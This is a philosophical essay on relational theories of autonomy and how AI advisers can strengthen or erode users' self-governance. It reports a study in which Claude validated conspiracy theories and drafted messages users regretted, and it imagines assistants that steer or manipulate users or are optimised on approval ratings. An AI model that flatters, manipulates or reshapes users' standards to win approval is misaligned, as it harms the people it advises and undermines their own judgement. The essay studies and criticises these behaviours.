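Relational theorists also disagree about whether autonomy restricts what a person can want. This question divides content-neutral from substantive accounts of the Deferential Wife. Many feminists favor content neutrality because it means a woman can be as autonomous in devoting herself to her family or religion as in living independently. It also distinguishes self-rule from being right, since a person can govern herself and still make a bad choice.

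Weakly substantive theories add a requirement about a person's attitude to herself. Trudy Govier, for instance, argues that nobody can reach an autonomous decision by reflection unless she trusts her own judgement. This requirement doesn't directly exclude any goal, though some goals may be hard to combine with the attitude. On strongly substantive theories, some goals cannot be autonomous however carefully the person has reflected. Diana Meyers, also writing in Veltman and Piper, discusses, for example, Susan Babbitt's view that autonomy requires people to act on their real interest in flourishing. On Meyers's reading, this view implies that someone from a marginalised group who has the talent for medical research cannot autonomously choose to be a pharmacist instead.

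These differences are separate from the question of whether relationships cause autonomy or are part of it. Friedman and Meyers hold content-neutral theories on which relationships are causes of autonomy. Andrea Westlund's theory is also neutral about ends, but it includes a relation to other people in the definition of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes strongly substantive theories as constitutive, because on these theories autonomy depends on conditions outside the person's own mind.

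For an adviser, the question about ends matters more than the question about causes. An adviser who accepted Babbitt's theory would have grounds for steering the future pharmacist towards research in the name of her own autonomy. One who held a content-neutral theory would consider how she came to choose pharmacy, and would accept her choice if she had thought it through. So a relational theory supports steering if it has a list of approved ends, but not just because it is relational.

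Meyers points out that a theory of autonomy can use values either to direct people to choose certain things or to describe what choosing involves. Her own theory and Westlund's use values only in the second way. An adviser could do the same, caring whether a person is open-minded and respects herself while leaving the decision to her. The adviser still wouldn't be completely neutral, because valuing open-mindedness conflicts with some people's beliefs, such as those of a novice nun who thinks she should accept her vocation without examining it.

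### Meyers on the skills of autonomy

In *Personale Autonomie ohne Transzendenz*, a German revision of part of her 1989 book, Meyers (2013) rejects the common picture of autonomy as peeling away the influence of parents and society until the real self is left. She doubts that anyone could do this and doesn't see why it would be liberating. A person who did find an untouched core would be bound by it, whatever it was like, and anyone born with an unfortunate nature would have no hope of governing herself.

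Meyers thinks autonomy is a competency, a set of skills that people use together, as they do when speaking a language. She groups the skills under self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction, which roughly mean finding out what one feels and values, deciding what sort of person to be, and acting on the result. Keller (1997), in *Autonomy, Relationality, and Feminist Ethics*, quotes a more concrete list from Meyers's earlier work. A person needs to think of several possible solutions, consider them with an open mind, and imagine how each would turn out. She must also notice reactions such as shame and pride, examine them critically, and compare the options systematically. Her true self is the changing collection of traits that emerges as she uses these skills. Other people taught her the skills and gave her most of the values she started with.

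Meyers illustrates the theory with two invented students. Martin's parents have prepared him all his life to follow his father into medicine, and have taught him to feel deeply guilty when he disappoints them. At college he excels in the sciences and takes the easiest courses he can find in other subjects. He finds medical school gruelling and often feels that he is meeting pointless requirements, but he never examines these feelings. By forty he is a respected and wealthy surgeon.

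Sharon's widowed father teaches tennis and hopes she will come to love sport as he does. He knows the dangers of parental influence, so he supports her in trying other things and is careful not to push, though he takes every chance to develop her talent. She wins a sports scholarship and samples courses in different fields. She comes to dislike the team's rivalry and to enjoy her studies more. After weighing the money in professional tennis and asking about other ways to fund her degree, she leaves the team to become a physiotherapist specialising in sports medicine. She knows her father will be disappointed, but he has not raised her to think that her choice would crush or betray him.

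Meyers finds nothing in Martin's story to suggest that he is autonomous in his career, whereas Sharon clearly is. Yet both sets of parents influenced their child's ends, and Sharon's father had an agenda. If he had loved the violin, she probably would not have a career treating sprained ankles. He failed the standard of strict non-steering, as Martin's parents did. The important difference is that he also gave his daughter practice in choosing and left her able to disappoint him.

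The stories illustrate the causal claim but don't prove it. Meyers arranged them so that every difference supports the claim, and Sharon may just be more curious than Martin. A son with her temperament, raised in Martin's home, might have thought hard about surgery and gladly chosen it.

Upbringing can also develop the skills unevenly. In Meyers's view, Western societies encourage girls to be emotionally receptive and perceptive, which helps them with self-discovery but not with defining or directing themselves, and boys tend to have the opposite problem. This view dates from the 1980s and is a very broad generalisation, but most people will know individuals who fit it. For example, a woman might be able to explain exactly how miserable her job makes her but have no idea how to change it, while her brother carries out one plan after another without noticing that he stopped enjoying them years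 ago. An adviser who asked them both about their feelings would mostly be helping the brother, because his sister already understands how she feels.

Autonomy can also be uneven in scope. Episodic autonomy is the ability to work out what one really wants to do in a particular situation. Programmatic autonomy is the ability to decide how to live, such as whether to have children or which career to pursue. Martin may make autonomous decisions about his patients every day in a career he never autonomously chose. Girls who learn early that marriage comes before everything else may become very good at making decisions within the only life they ever saw as possible. Programmatic autonomy also spares people a lot of deliberation. When Sharon's old coaches try to tempt her back, she refuses without deliberating, and her refusals are autonomous because they follow from her own plan.

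An adviser who answers only the questions he is asked will mostly help with episodic choices. An AI assistant could have helped Martin with every exam and rota for twenty years without ever addressing the choice he didn't make.

Meyers's theory is more demanding than its neutrality suggests, because it requires an autonomous person to have a fairly integrated personality. Her example is Stanley, a social worker who is sometimes fiercely ambitious and sometimes far too modest, depending only on his mood. He knows this about himself and doesn't mind. Meyers says he is still not fully autonomous, because he wants both to excel and to get on with his colleagues, and he either cannot have both or has not found out how. An adviser who agreed with her would encourage Stanley to sort this out, even though he is content. In other work, Meyers makes more room for divided selves, particularly in people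 whose race, class and gender pull them in different directions.

### Education programmes on genital cutting

Meyers tested her theory on a much harder case, female genital cutting, in which people cut or remove part of a girl's or woman's genitals for non-medical reasons. In *Feminism and Women's Autonomy* (2000), she argued that women exercise real agency whether they go along with the practice or resist it, and that those who resist are not necessarily more autonomous. Some women conclude that marriage, children or the cohesion of their culture matter more to them than bodily integrity. But Meyers also accepted that a theory like hers could make the conditions for autonomy too easy to meet. She wrote that a self that functions smoothly might still need "rigorous scrutiny and drastic overhaul".

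She therefore looked at education programmes that had engaged women's skills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of these programmes. One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, acknowledge how complicated those feelings were, and take them seriously. Another asked women to empathise with women who had suffered infections and with families grieving for women and girls who had died. In a third, women imagined the lives of others who shared their religion but came from different cultures.

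According to Meyers, such programmes strengthened women's introspection, empathy and imagination without alienating them from their culture, which would have damaged their autonomy in another way. She calls this autonomy within culture. It does not require anyone to endorse the practice or resign themselves to it.

People who organise such programmes generally hope that women will give up the practice. Those who do count as steering under the strict standard. If they had wanted the practice to continue, they would have run different sessions or none, and some of the women would have come away with different views. It is less clear whether they manipulated anyone, and the three programmes differ on this.

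The session on sexuality is the easiest to defend, because a woman who explores her feelings may find pride in the ceremony as well as pain or anger. Imagining other women of the same religion is more likely to lead in one direction, but it does so by showing women that they really could keep the faith without the cutting. The session on infection and death is more worrying. The organisers asked women to empathise with victims of the practice but not with, for example, a girl who could not find a husband because her parents had refused to have her cut. This is similar to what the colleague did when he told the would-be carpenter only about ruined backs. A defender could reply that the women already knew all about marriage prospects and had heard very little about infection, so a one-sided session gave them a more balanced picture. That may well be true, but a manipulator would give the same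 defence, and whether it holds depends on what the women knew beforehand.

One way to tell skill-building from persuasion is to check whether the skills carry over to other subjects. If a programme has strengthened a woman's imagination and introspection, she should be able to use them on matters the organisers had no opinion about, such as whether to start a business. She should also be able to question the programme itself, and ask why nobody mentioned the girl without a husband. If only her view of cutting has changed, the organisers have persuaded her, perhaps rightly, but they have not made her much more autonomous. The number of women who abandon the practice therefore doesn't measure what Meyers cares about, because she would count a woman who thought hard and kept to the custom as a success, though the organisers probably would not.

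Genital cutting is also an unusual case, because people mostly do it to girls too young to decide for themselves. Protecting those girls is a reason to persuade their mothers, whether or not it makes the mothers more autonomous. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Rethinking the Ethics and Politics of the Global Campaign* discusses a 2025 essay on the unintended harms of the main international campaign against the practice. So the programmes do not show that steering is harmless, but they do suggest that an adviser with strong hopes about the outcome can still give people practice in thinking for themselves.

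### A test for a conversation

Meyers's account suggests that we can judge any conversation about what to do by whether it leaves the person better able to find out and decide what she cares about. This test doesn't depend on what the person decides, and even a scrupulously neutral adviser can fail it.

Meyers wrote mainly about childrearing and education. Keller extended Meyers's account to adults, asking how someone whose upbringing did not make her autonomous could still become so. She argues that friends can do part of this together. A friend can help a person think of options she had missed and imagine what they would be like. But only the person herself can attend to and examine her own shame or pride, and judge whether a choice is consistent with her self-respect. A friend who does this for her oversteps by claiming to know and express her values for her.

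Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether she should move home to look after her father. The assistant could help her decide by mentioning arrangements she hasn't considered, such as sharing the care with her brother or paying someone to come in the mornings, and by asking her to picture an ordinary weekday under each one. Keller's objection would apply if the assistant told her that she would never forgive herself for staying away.

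Keller draws the line in a good place, but friends often help by working close to it. Someone who knew Martin well might have remarked that he only ever complained about medicine, and asked whether he had wanted to do it in the first place. That observation about his feelings would probably have been the most useful thing anyone could have said to him. The friend would not have been overstepping, because Martin could have disagreed. Answering the question for him as well would have been overstepping.

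The test also counts against some advice that looks very helpful. People get better at these skills by using them. If an assistant set out all of the woman's options, compared them and recommended the best, she might make a better decision without improving her ability to decide. That may not matter once, but it probably will if she brings the assistant every decision for ten years. As with Kessler's definition, almost any adviser could believe he was passing the test unless somebody looked at how people handle their next decision.

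The test also settles how to advise the Deferential Wife about her move. An adviser who applied it would ask what she would miss about the old city, because the question gives her practice in self-discovery without telling her what to want. She could answer that she would miss nothing and go ahead with the move.

### Past help and present influence

Someone might accept all of this about upbringing and still deny that it affects how we should treat adults. A woman owes her ability to reason to her parents and teachers, but the teacher who taught her to read has no say in what she reads as an adult. It doesn't follow from their early help that they may keep shaping her, let alone that a company's AI system may.

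Friedman points out in Veltman and Piper's collection that a person can, without contradiction, use her capacity for critical reflection against the very people who gave it to her. The people who enable her to think for herself may also be different from those she is resisting, since one community often gives a person the perspective to defy another. If past help created a right to influence someone, Martin's parents would have as good a claim to it as anyone.

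The case for present influence depends on whether adults still need other people to use their skills well and improve them, rather than on a debt. Keller observes that people facing a major decision often turn to a friend because they know the limits of their own thinking. She also draws on Meyers's idea that self-respect and autonomy reinforce each other, so someone who has little of either can build both by practising. If that is true, Martin's upbringing is no reason to give up on him at forty.

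An adviser who relies on this argument has to show that he is helping the person now. It is not enough that he or others helped in the past. He also needs the person's permission in a way that parents do not, because a small child cannot decide whether to have an upbringing. Martin can tell a friend not to interfere. The friend may still hope that Martin will leave surgery, as long as his questions would be just as useful to Martin if he decided to stay.

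## Whether the person would accept how they were influenced

Martin can tell a friend to keep out of his career, but most influence happens during conversations about something else, before people can permit or forbid it. Some philosophers therefore ask whether the person accepts the influence afterwards, or would accept it if she thought about it. On their theories, a desire that came from a father, a film or a chatbot can still be the person's own.

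### Frankfurt and the hypnotist

The Deferential Wife may well count as autonomous on Frankfurt's theory, which starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette and also wish the craving did not move her. For Frankfurt, a desire is her own if she wholeheartedly wants it to move her to act. This depends only on how her attitudes fit together now, not on how she acquired them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* calls such views "current time-slice theories".

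Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want to give him her savings. If he does nothing else, she will fail Frankfurt's test, because the desire will puzzle her and she will wish it would go away. A more thorough hypnotist also makes her want to act on the desire, removes her doubts, and convinces her that generosity towards him expresses who she is. She now identifies with the desire wholeheartedly and passes the test, though hardly anyone would say that she governs herself. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) describes this as an objection to any account that considers only a person's psychological structure at the time of action, since someone who can install the whole structure can make sure that it passes.

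A defender of Frankfurt could accept the result, on the grounds that nobody chooses the causes of their deepest attitudes and hypnosis may just be an unusual cause. Christman also agrees that people don't choose these causes, and observes in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that no person is "self-made". He therefore needs a way to distinguish the hypnotist from parents and teachers, who are also outside sources of people's desires.

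### Christman's test

Christman's solution is to ask what the person would think of the process. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the original conditions, which come to this. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
- her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
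- her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The hypnotised woman fails this test because she would have tried to stop the hypnotist if she had been able to watch the process, and because a trance clearly inhibits self-reflection.

Christman revised the test in his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*, and *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) sets out the new version in full. This non-alienation test requires a person to be competent to act on her values and to reflect on them. It also requires that she would not be alienated from a value if she reflected critically on it in a variety of conditions, knowing how it arose and with nothing distorting her reflection. She is alienated from a value if she feels constrained by it and decidedly wants to repudiate it, because it cannot be part of any story of her life that she finds acceptable. Christman does not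 require full approval, because most people live with some inner conflict and accept parts of themselves with a certain irony.

The two versions can give different results. Suppose a man took up running because his brother mocked his weight. He still resents the mockery and would have stopped it if he could, but he now loves running. His love of running is probably not autonomous by the 1991 test, because he would have resisted the way it developed, but it is autonomous by the 2009 test, because he is not alienated from the result. The 2009 test seems right about the man, since people often come by good things in bad ways. But it would be a poor standard for his brother or any adviser, because it would let them manipulate people freely as long as those people ended up liking what they had become. To judge an adviser, we should ask whether the person accepts the result and whether she would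 accept the method.

Quante also complains that Christman compares only two extremes, wholehearted approval and an alienation deep enough to stop someone functioning. Many people fall in between, disliking something about themselves somewhat but carrying on. In Quante's view, Christman's test excludes only the deep alienation and gives little help with milder cases. A user who felt vaguely uneasy about how an assistant had talked her into a decision would probably pass the test.

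Another difficulty is that the test is hypothetical. The reviewer of Christman's *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that someone who has never examined her life could be fully autonomous by this test, provided that reflection would not have alienated her. The reviewer thinks autonomy requires at least some actual reflection. Otherwise other people can decide for her what she would have concluded, which fits badly with Christman's insistence that people should speak for themselves. An assistant that guesses what its user would accept is also deciding this on someone else's behalf.

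### Friedman's endorsement and her threshold

Friedman requires more for autonomy than the absence of alienation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people act autonomously when they act on desires they have endorsed on reflection. Reflection can end in wholehearted commitment, half-hearted commitment, or repudiation. It need not be slow or even conscious, and it can involve feelings. For example, a woman who notices that she feels low every Sunday evening may already be reflecting on her job.

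Friedman applies this to a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Fear and pressure make her choices a less reliable guide to what she cares about. But Friedman holds that her decision to stay can be autonomous if these beliefs are what she cares about most. The woman may see that staying will reduce her future autonomy and decide that other things matter more.

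Friedman is still reluctant to call the woman autonomous to the highest degree. She proposes a threshold for autonomy, which the woman's choice meets if it reflects her deepest commitments. Above the threshold, people who live by "autonomy-devaluing norms" are less autonomous than people who reject such norms altogether.

An adviser who tries only to get people over the threshold would act very differently from one who tries to get them as far above it as possible. The first would help the woman find out what she cares about and then, as far as her autonomy is concerned, accept her answer, though he would have other reasons to worry about someone whose husband hits her. The second would always have a reason to talk religious women out of traditional marriages. The higher degrees of autonomy also fit awkwardly with a content-neutral theory. If two women reflect equally well and one stays while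 the other leaves, Friedman ranks the one who leaves higher. She may well have more autonomy later in life, but it is hard to see why that would make her decision more her own than the other woman's decision to stay.

### Benson's student

Benson objected that a person can absorb an oppressive norm so completely that reflection would never turn her against it. His example is an eighteen-year-old student who does very well in her studies, has many friends and leads an active life, but has learned from the fashion industry to measure her worth by her appearance. She regularly feels bad about herself because she does not have the right look, and she spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and body shape.

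She passes Christman's original test if she would not have resisted coming to think this way had she attended to how it was happening. Benson thinks it implausible that she would have resisted. The norm is so deeply ingrained that she would have watched herself learn it and considered it good advice. She is unhappy with her skin but accepts the standard by which she judges it. So she passes the test, although many people feel that something other than herself is governing her.

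Christman's later version addresses her case more fully because it requires reflection in a variety of conditions. A summer on a farm where nobody cared how she looked might change her mind, but Benson's point is that her belief may not depend on her surroundings. Christman could also say that the beauty norm distorts her reflection. He would then need to explain why this norm distorts reflection and a norm of, say, hard work does not, which is difficult without a list of bad norms.

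Quante describes the underlying dilemma. If we imagine the student reflecting with her own outlook, she will approve of what she has learned. She may reject it if we give her a better outlook, but then the judgment is ours, and we no longer learn much about her in particular from the test. Benson's own early theory required a person to be able to recognise the standards that apply to her situation and use them to judge what she might do. The student may be unable to judge her own worth by any standard except the one that makes her miserable.

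This looks like a serious problem for using the test on an AI assistant, because a student who asks for a skincare routine and gets one will have no complaint. But however much she likes make-up, she would probably be furious to learn that a cosmetics company had built the assistant to make its users feel slightly worse about their faces so that they would buy more. People who cannot see anything wrong with a norm can often see that somebody is taking advantage of them. Christman's test is therefore better at detecting an adviser with a hidden aim than a culture that nobody designed, as long as the account of how the desire arose includes that aim.

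### Reliance that a person would endorse

Anthropic applies a test of this kind in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), where reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in writing it, so it is fine for her to rely on Claude. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her own skills.

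"Endorse" is closer to Friedman's standard than to Christman's. A man who lets Claude write all his emails and has no feelings about it is not alienated from the habit, but he may not endorse it. Because the standard concerns what he would endorse, Claude has to predict the result of reflection he may never do. That is usually easy when someone wants help with code, but much harder when someone asks every evening what to say to her husband.

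The constitution also treats reliance differently where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in someone's interest, so the person's own verdict is not the only test. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. Even if a lonely man might reflect carefully and endorse having Claude as his only confidant, Claude should presumably still encourage him to see people. Askell and colleagues defend this kind of judgement by appealing to humanity's accumulated wisdom about being good for someone, which generally condemns flattery, fostering isolation and moralising.

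That is a sensible addition, because it protects people who would judge badly on reflection. It also makes the standard not purely the user's, and brings in the outside judgement that Quante thought hypothetical reflection could hardly avoid. Anthropic could reduce the guesswork by having Claude ask, for example, "Do you want me to keep drafting these, or would you like to try the next one yourself?" The question takes a few seconds to answer, and it prompts the user to do a little of the reflection that Claude would otherwise have to predict.

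### When a conversation changes the standards

Asking people whether they accept how they were influenced works only if their answer is independent of that influence. Suppose a man talks to an assistant every night for a year about a quarrel with his brother. At first he believes family matters more than old grievances. The assistant sympathises with him, talks about boundaries, and describes the brother as toxic. By the end of the year the brothers no longer speak, and the man says the conversations opened his eyes. He has reflected, he is sincere, and he is not alienated from anything, but he is judging the conversations by standards he learned from them.

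A test of later approval is circular, because the standards by which a person judges a conversation afterwards depend partly on the conversation itself, as well as on the standards she started with. An adviser who can choose the conversation can therefore choose one that leads her to approve of it. Her approval may then be evidence only of the adviser's skill. If a company trains an assistant on its users' ratings, the training will favour whatever conversations leave people approving of them, even if no one intends it.

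Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, similarly model AI systems as acting both on the world and on the states from which people evaluate it. They review decades of research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences as they go along. After making a choice, for example, people tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their preferences were weak to begin with. Framing also has an effect, for example in how a genetic counsellor states a risk. So asking someone whether she endorses her reliance on an assistant may help produce the endorsement. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the worst case, in which a system's objectives become the user's preferences through prolonged interaction and the system then appears to serve her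 wishes.

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before chatbots existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's judgements about her desires as much as the desires themselves. If a higher judgement has to check each judgement, the checking never ends. Christman tries to stop the regress by requiring reflection to be free of distorting factors. This requirement handles trances, exhaustion and panic, but not obviously the case of the man and his brother, because the man may be reasoning well from premises he did not hold a year ago.

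Good influence also often changes the standards by which a person later judges it. A heavy drinker who would have scorned a recovery programme may, two years later, be grateful that his sister dragged him to one, but he approves by standards he acquired in the process. If later approval counted for nothing, most of education would be suspect. Later approval is still some evidence that an influence was good, but it cannot by itself distinguish the sister's influence from the flattering assistant's.

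### Reflecting before, later, or with someone else

One remedy is to ask people before the influence begins. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others wanted an impartial AI. If an assistant tried to change the views of someone who had said this, her being pleased with the result would not justify the attempt.

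But a person's earlier standards are not always better. The drinker would have refused his sister's help, and Benson's student already accepts the beauty norm when she first opens the app. It seems wiser to ask people in advance about methods than about results. A woman may not know what she will think about her marriage in six months, but she can say now that she wants an adviser that challenges her and doesn't flatter her. She can later check the conversations against that request, even if her opinion of the marriage has completely changed.

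Another remedy is a break. Hunger, arousal, stress and long late-night conversations all affect what people want, so a decision that still looks right after a break has passed a modest version of Christman's "variety of conditions" test. Breaks take little effort and are good at revealing the effects of pressure and excitement. They do little about a slow change of standards, because the man with the estranged brother would still hold his new beliefs afterward.

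Other people can help with that, because the conversations have not changed their standards. An old friend might remind him that his brother drove through the night to be with him when their mother died. Friends have their own biases, though, and they help least when everyone shares the same one. The student's friends, for example, probably admire her make-up. If most of a person's friends consulted the same assistant about their own families, they might also have learned to see people as toxic. Friends therefore become less reliable for this purpose as an assistant becomes more popular.

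An adviser can also disclose the influence while it is happening. Christman asks what a person would have done if she had attended to the process, and an adviser can often draw her attention to it. An assistant could truthfully have told the man on any evening of that year, "I've been taking your side, and I have only heard your side." If the advice still works after he hears this, it probably did not depend on his failing to notice the influence. Disclosure would stop the cosmetics company, but it would not help Benson's student much with the norm itself.

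### Sharma's study of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often these problems arise. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with her values. A conversation disempowers her to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions.

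The researchers could rarely tell a user's authentic values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion. A conversation has potential for reality distortion if it could lead the user to false beliefs. It has potential for value judgement distortion if she delegates moral judgements to the AI, and for action distortion if she hands over decisions or actions in which her values are at stake. Claude models rated each conversation on a scale from none to severe, and over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's.

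Severe potential was rare. For reality distortion, the most common kind, it appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and for each of the other two kinds, in between 0.01% and 0.1%. At 100 million conversations a day, though, 0.076% would be about 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was far more common where people discussed their lives. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

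The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, typically to partners, former partners or relatives, and many regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me" or said that they should have listened to their intuition. These reactions are very close to what Christman means by alienation, and they show that the test can work on real people soon after the event.

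Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs did not regret anything. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had validated, and most of them went on believing it. They thought the conversations had helped them. These cases concern beliefs, not ends, but they show that a person's later approval can mean little when the conversation has changed what she judges by.

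User ratings show the same problem on a larger scale. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds. The share was well below average in conversations with signs that someone had acted against her values, but this is partly true by definition, since regret was one of the signs. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less directive reply. The researchers allow that the ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer. Even so, a company that trained on such ratings alone would reward some of the conversations it should worry about. The researchers also tested a standard preference model, which predicts the replies people prefer and serves as a reward in training. It neither encouraged nor discouraged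 disempowering replies very much.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could periodically check in with users. This would give people a chance to reflect, but an assistant that has spent a year shaping a user's standards is not well suited to ask her whether she likes them.

They detected no actual distortion of value judgements in the main sample. They rightly warn that some may still have occurred, because people can lose themselves gradually and notice only years later. But it is also unclear what would have counted as distortion. By values they mean deep guiding principles, which they say, citing Rogers, each person must discover for herself. They also write of a capacity to sense directly what matters. On this view, a person's values already exist, and an AI's opinions can hide them.

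Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would destroy a forest. It would be bad if an assistant unconsciously pressured her into thinking that people's economic needs should come first. But suppose it tells her about the unemployed families nearby, and she changes her mind after thinking about them for a week. She may have discovered that she always cared about such families. Or she may have come to care about them because of the conversation, in which case, on a theory like Taylor's or Meyers's, her new judgement may be just as much her own. The idea of discovery does not help distinguish the second case from pressure. To do that, the researchers need something like Christman's question about whether she would accept how she came to change her mind, and they would then have to deal with its circularity.

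The rating scale has the same bias. A conversation gets the best rating for value judgements if the AI clarifies the user's own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. A friend who said "Yes, I think you were unfair to your sister" would probably get a worse rating. The scale already assumes much of the non-steering ideal, so a high score cannot be independent evidence that the ideal is correct. When the researchers tested the preference model, they found that their grader sometimes judged identical advice differently because one reply had added a phrase such as "but you know best". Such a phrase may remind a user that she can disagree, but it is unlikely to make someone else's judgement her own.

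The researchers say that deference is not in itself disempowering. But in the conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgement distortion, they found that users very often asked for moral verdicts and rarely pushed back. A woman who asks whether she was unfair, hears that she was, and argues about it has not delegated her judgement. The lack of argument is therefore more worrying than the requests, although some users may have questioned the answer after the conversation ended.

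## How others strengthen or weaken a person's trust in their own judgement

Some people who asked Claude for moral verdicts and didn't dispute them probably agreed. Others may have disagreed but thought their own opinion deserved little weight against the assistant's. Such a person might have every skill on Meyers's list and accept how she came by her values, yet still not govern herself, because she doesn't act on her own conclusions. Several relational theorists have therefore argued that autonomy also requires certain attitudes toward oneself. Other people can strengthen or weaken these attitudes, often without meaning to.

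### Govier and McLeod on self-trust

In *Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem* (1993), Govier holds that autonomy requires self-trust, or reliance on one's own judgement and competence. Someone who trusts herself in this sense thinks well of her motives and abilities, is willing to depend on them, and accepts that they may let her down. She can also trust other people.

Reflection does little for a person who won't rely on the result. Suppose a woman thinks about a job offer as well as anyone would and decides to refuse it, but then accepts because she assumes she always gets such decisions wrong.

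Govier looked at the experiences of women who had survived rape or incest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these women tended to blame themselves, value themselves less, and think less of their competence and judgement. On Govier's account, an assault damages a woman's autonomy by lowering her trust in herself, which weakens the reflection she needs to govern her life.

Carolyn McLeod, who writes about self-trust in medicine, thinks that much gentler influences can have a similar effect. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Anna miscarries six weeks into a pregnancy. She is in turmoil and feels unable to put her emotions into words. McLeod thinks this is partly because the people around her tend not to regard such an early loss as a reason to grieve. People tell women in her position that the miscarriage was a blessing in disguise, or that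 it could have been worse, because they could have lost a baby. McLeod says that people who respond this way fail to "give uptake" to the woman's feelings.

Constance Perry, in a 2003 review of McLeod's *Self-Trust and Reproductive Autonomy*, explains how this can weaken a person's trust in her own judgement. People judge how far to trust themselves partly by comparing their reactions with other people's. If everyone else's response conflicts with hers, a woman may decide that hers is mistaken. This can happen to Anna without anyone telling her that she is a poor judge of her own feelings, and the people who console her are probably trying to be kind. But if she believes she shouldn't be feeling the loss, she will find it hard to work out what it means to her.

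### Benson's physician's wife

In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, a husband tricks his wife into doubting her sanity so that he can get some jewels. Paul Benson's 1994 paper on free agency describes a husband who does similar harm to his wife without meaning to deceive her. He is a physician, and she is excitable, imaginative and passionate, and sometimes has emotional outbursts in public. Following the medicine of his day, he believes her temperament is an illness and treats her as unstable. She trusts both him and his science, so she comes to believe him. She becomes helpless and disoriented and loses her sense of her own worth.

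Her reasoning stays intact. She reached her low opinion of herself sensibly, by believing a qualified person she had good reason to trust. She still knows what she values and can work out what to do about it. But Benson thinks she no longer feels competent to answer for her conduct by standards that others might fairly apply to her. If she concludes that a guest has insulted her, for example, she will wonder whether it was only her nerves, and say nothing.

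Benson uses the case against theories like Christman's, because the wife had no objection to the process that changed her. In *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, Robert Allen (2008) replies that she would object if she learned that the diagnosis was wrong. That reply may cover too many cases, since people would presumably object to any false information they had acted on, and nobody loses their autonomy by taking an umbrella because of a bad forecast. Allen answers that the diagnosis, unlike the forecast, disables a person's ability to evaluate herself, which she needs in order to use her other skills. This seems right, because she will find out that the forecast was wrong when it stays dry, but if she believes that she cannot judge anything, she will also distrust evidence that could correct her.

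Daventry, in *Seeing Oneself as a Source of Reasons*, doubts that Benson has correctly identified what the wife in *Gaslight* loses. She blames herself for stealing a watch that her husband planted in her handbag, so she does hold herself answerable. In a more ordinary case, a senior academic slaps a junior colleague on the behind. Other colleagues tell her he's just an old guy and she shouldn't be so sensitive, and she decides she owes him sympathy. She doesn't doubt her memory or her responsibility for what she does next. In Daventry's view, she has stopped seeing herself as a source of reasons, so her own discomfort no longer seems to her to count. A trusted friend could contribute by sincerely advising her that women do best to get used to such things.

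Daventry also retells the true story of Jane Mickelson, a student who went to visit a man she hardly knew. He drove her to a party that turned out to be their wedding reception, because he had told his family they had just married. Mickelson's father and stepmother had taught her that other people's happiness mattered more than hers, and she played along for most of the weekend before she managed to tell the family the truth. The Deferential Wife may be in a similar position, since she hardly treats her own wishes as reasons.

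### Justified self-trust

An adviser should not always build up people's trust in themselves. Govier accepts that a person can trust herself too much, and McLeod makes this part of her theory. She defines self-trust as optimism about one's own competence and moral integrity, and thinks it supports autonomy only when it is justified. People who overestimate their competence fail this requirement, as do people who underestimate it.

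Overconfidence can also damage autonomy, though the reason is less obvious. A man who wrongly believes he can pick shares may lose his savings, but he still seems to be governing himself, only badly. In *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy*, Hinchman and Westlund (2023) call such narrow-minded confidence "a pathology of autonomy" because a person's judgement is supposed to respond to her reasons, and a judgement too rigid to do so has failed at self-government.

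This reply could confuse governing oneself with being right. It works best when the person is failing by his own standards. Suppose a man wants above all to save his marriage, but is so sure he is a good husband that he ignores everything his wife tells him. We don't need a theory of which ends are good to see that his confidence is keeping him from what he wants. The same may not be true of the man who picks shares, if he knows his record and enjoys the gamble.

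Low confidence can also be accurate without being justified. Perry describes a woman who doesn't trust herself to make complicated medical decisions, because people have always told her that uneducated women can't. She may in fact currently be bad at such decisions. McLeod still regards her distrust as unjustified, because it rests on what a prejudiced society has told her. An adviser who only matched her confidence to her present ability would do nothing to undo the effects of that prejudice. McLeod wants health professionals to correct the false belief and then guide the patient through the decision in a way that helps her trust herself.

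These theories suggest that a good conversation partner neither wears down a person's confidence in her judgement nor inflates it beyond what that judgement deserves, and that he helps her judgement improve where he can.

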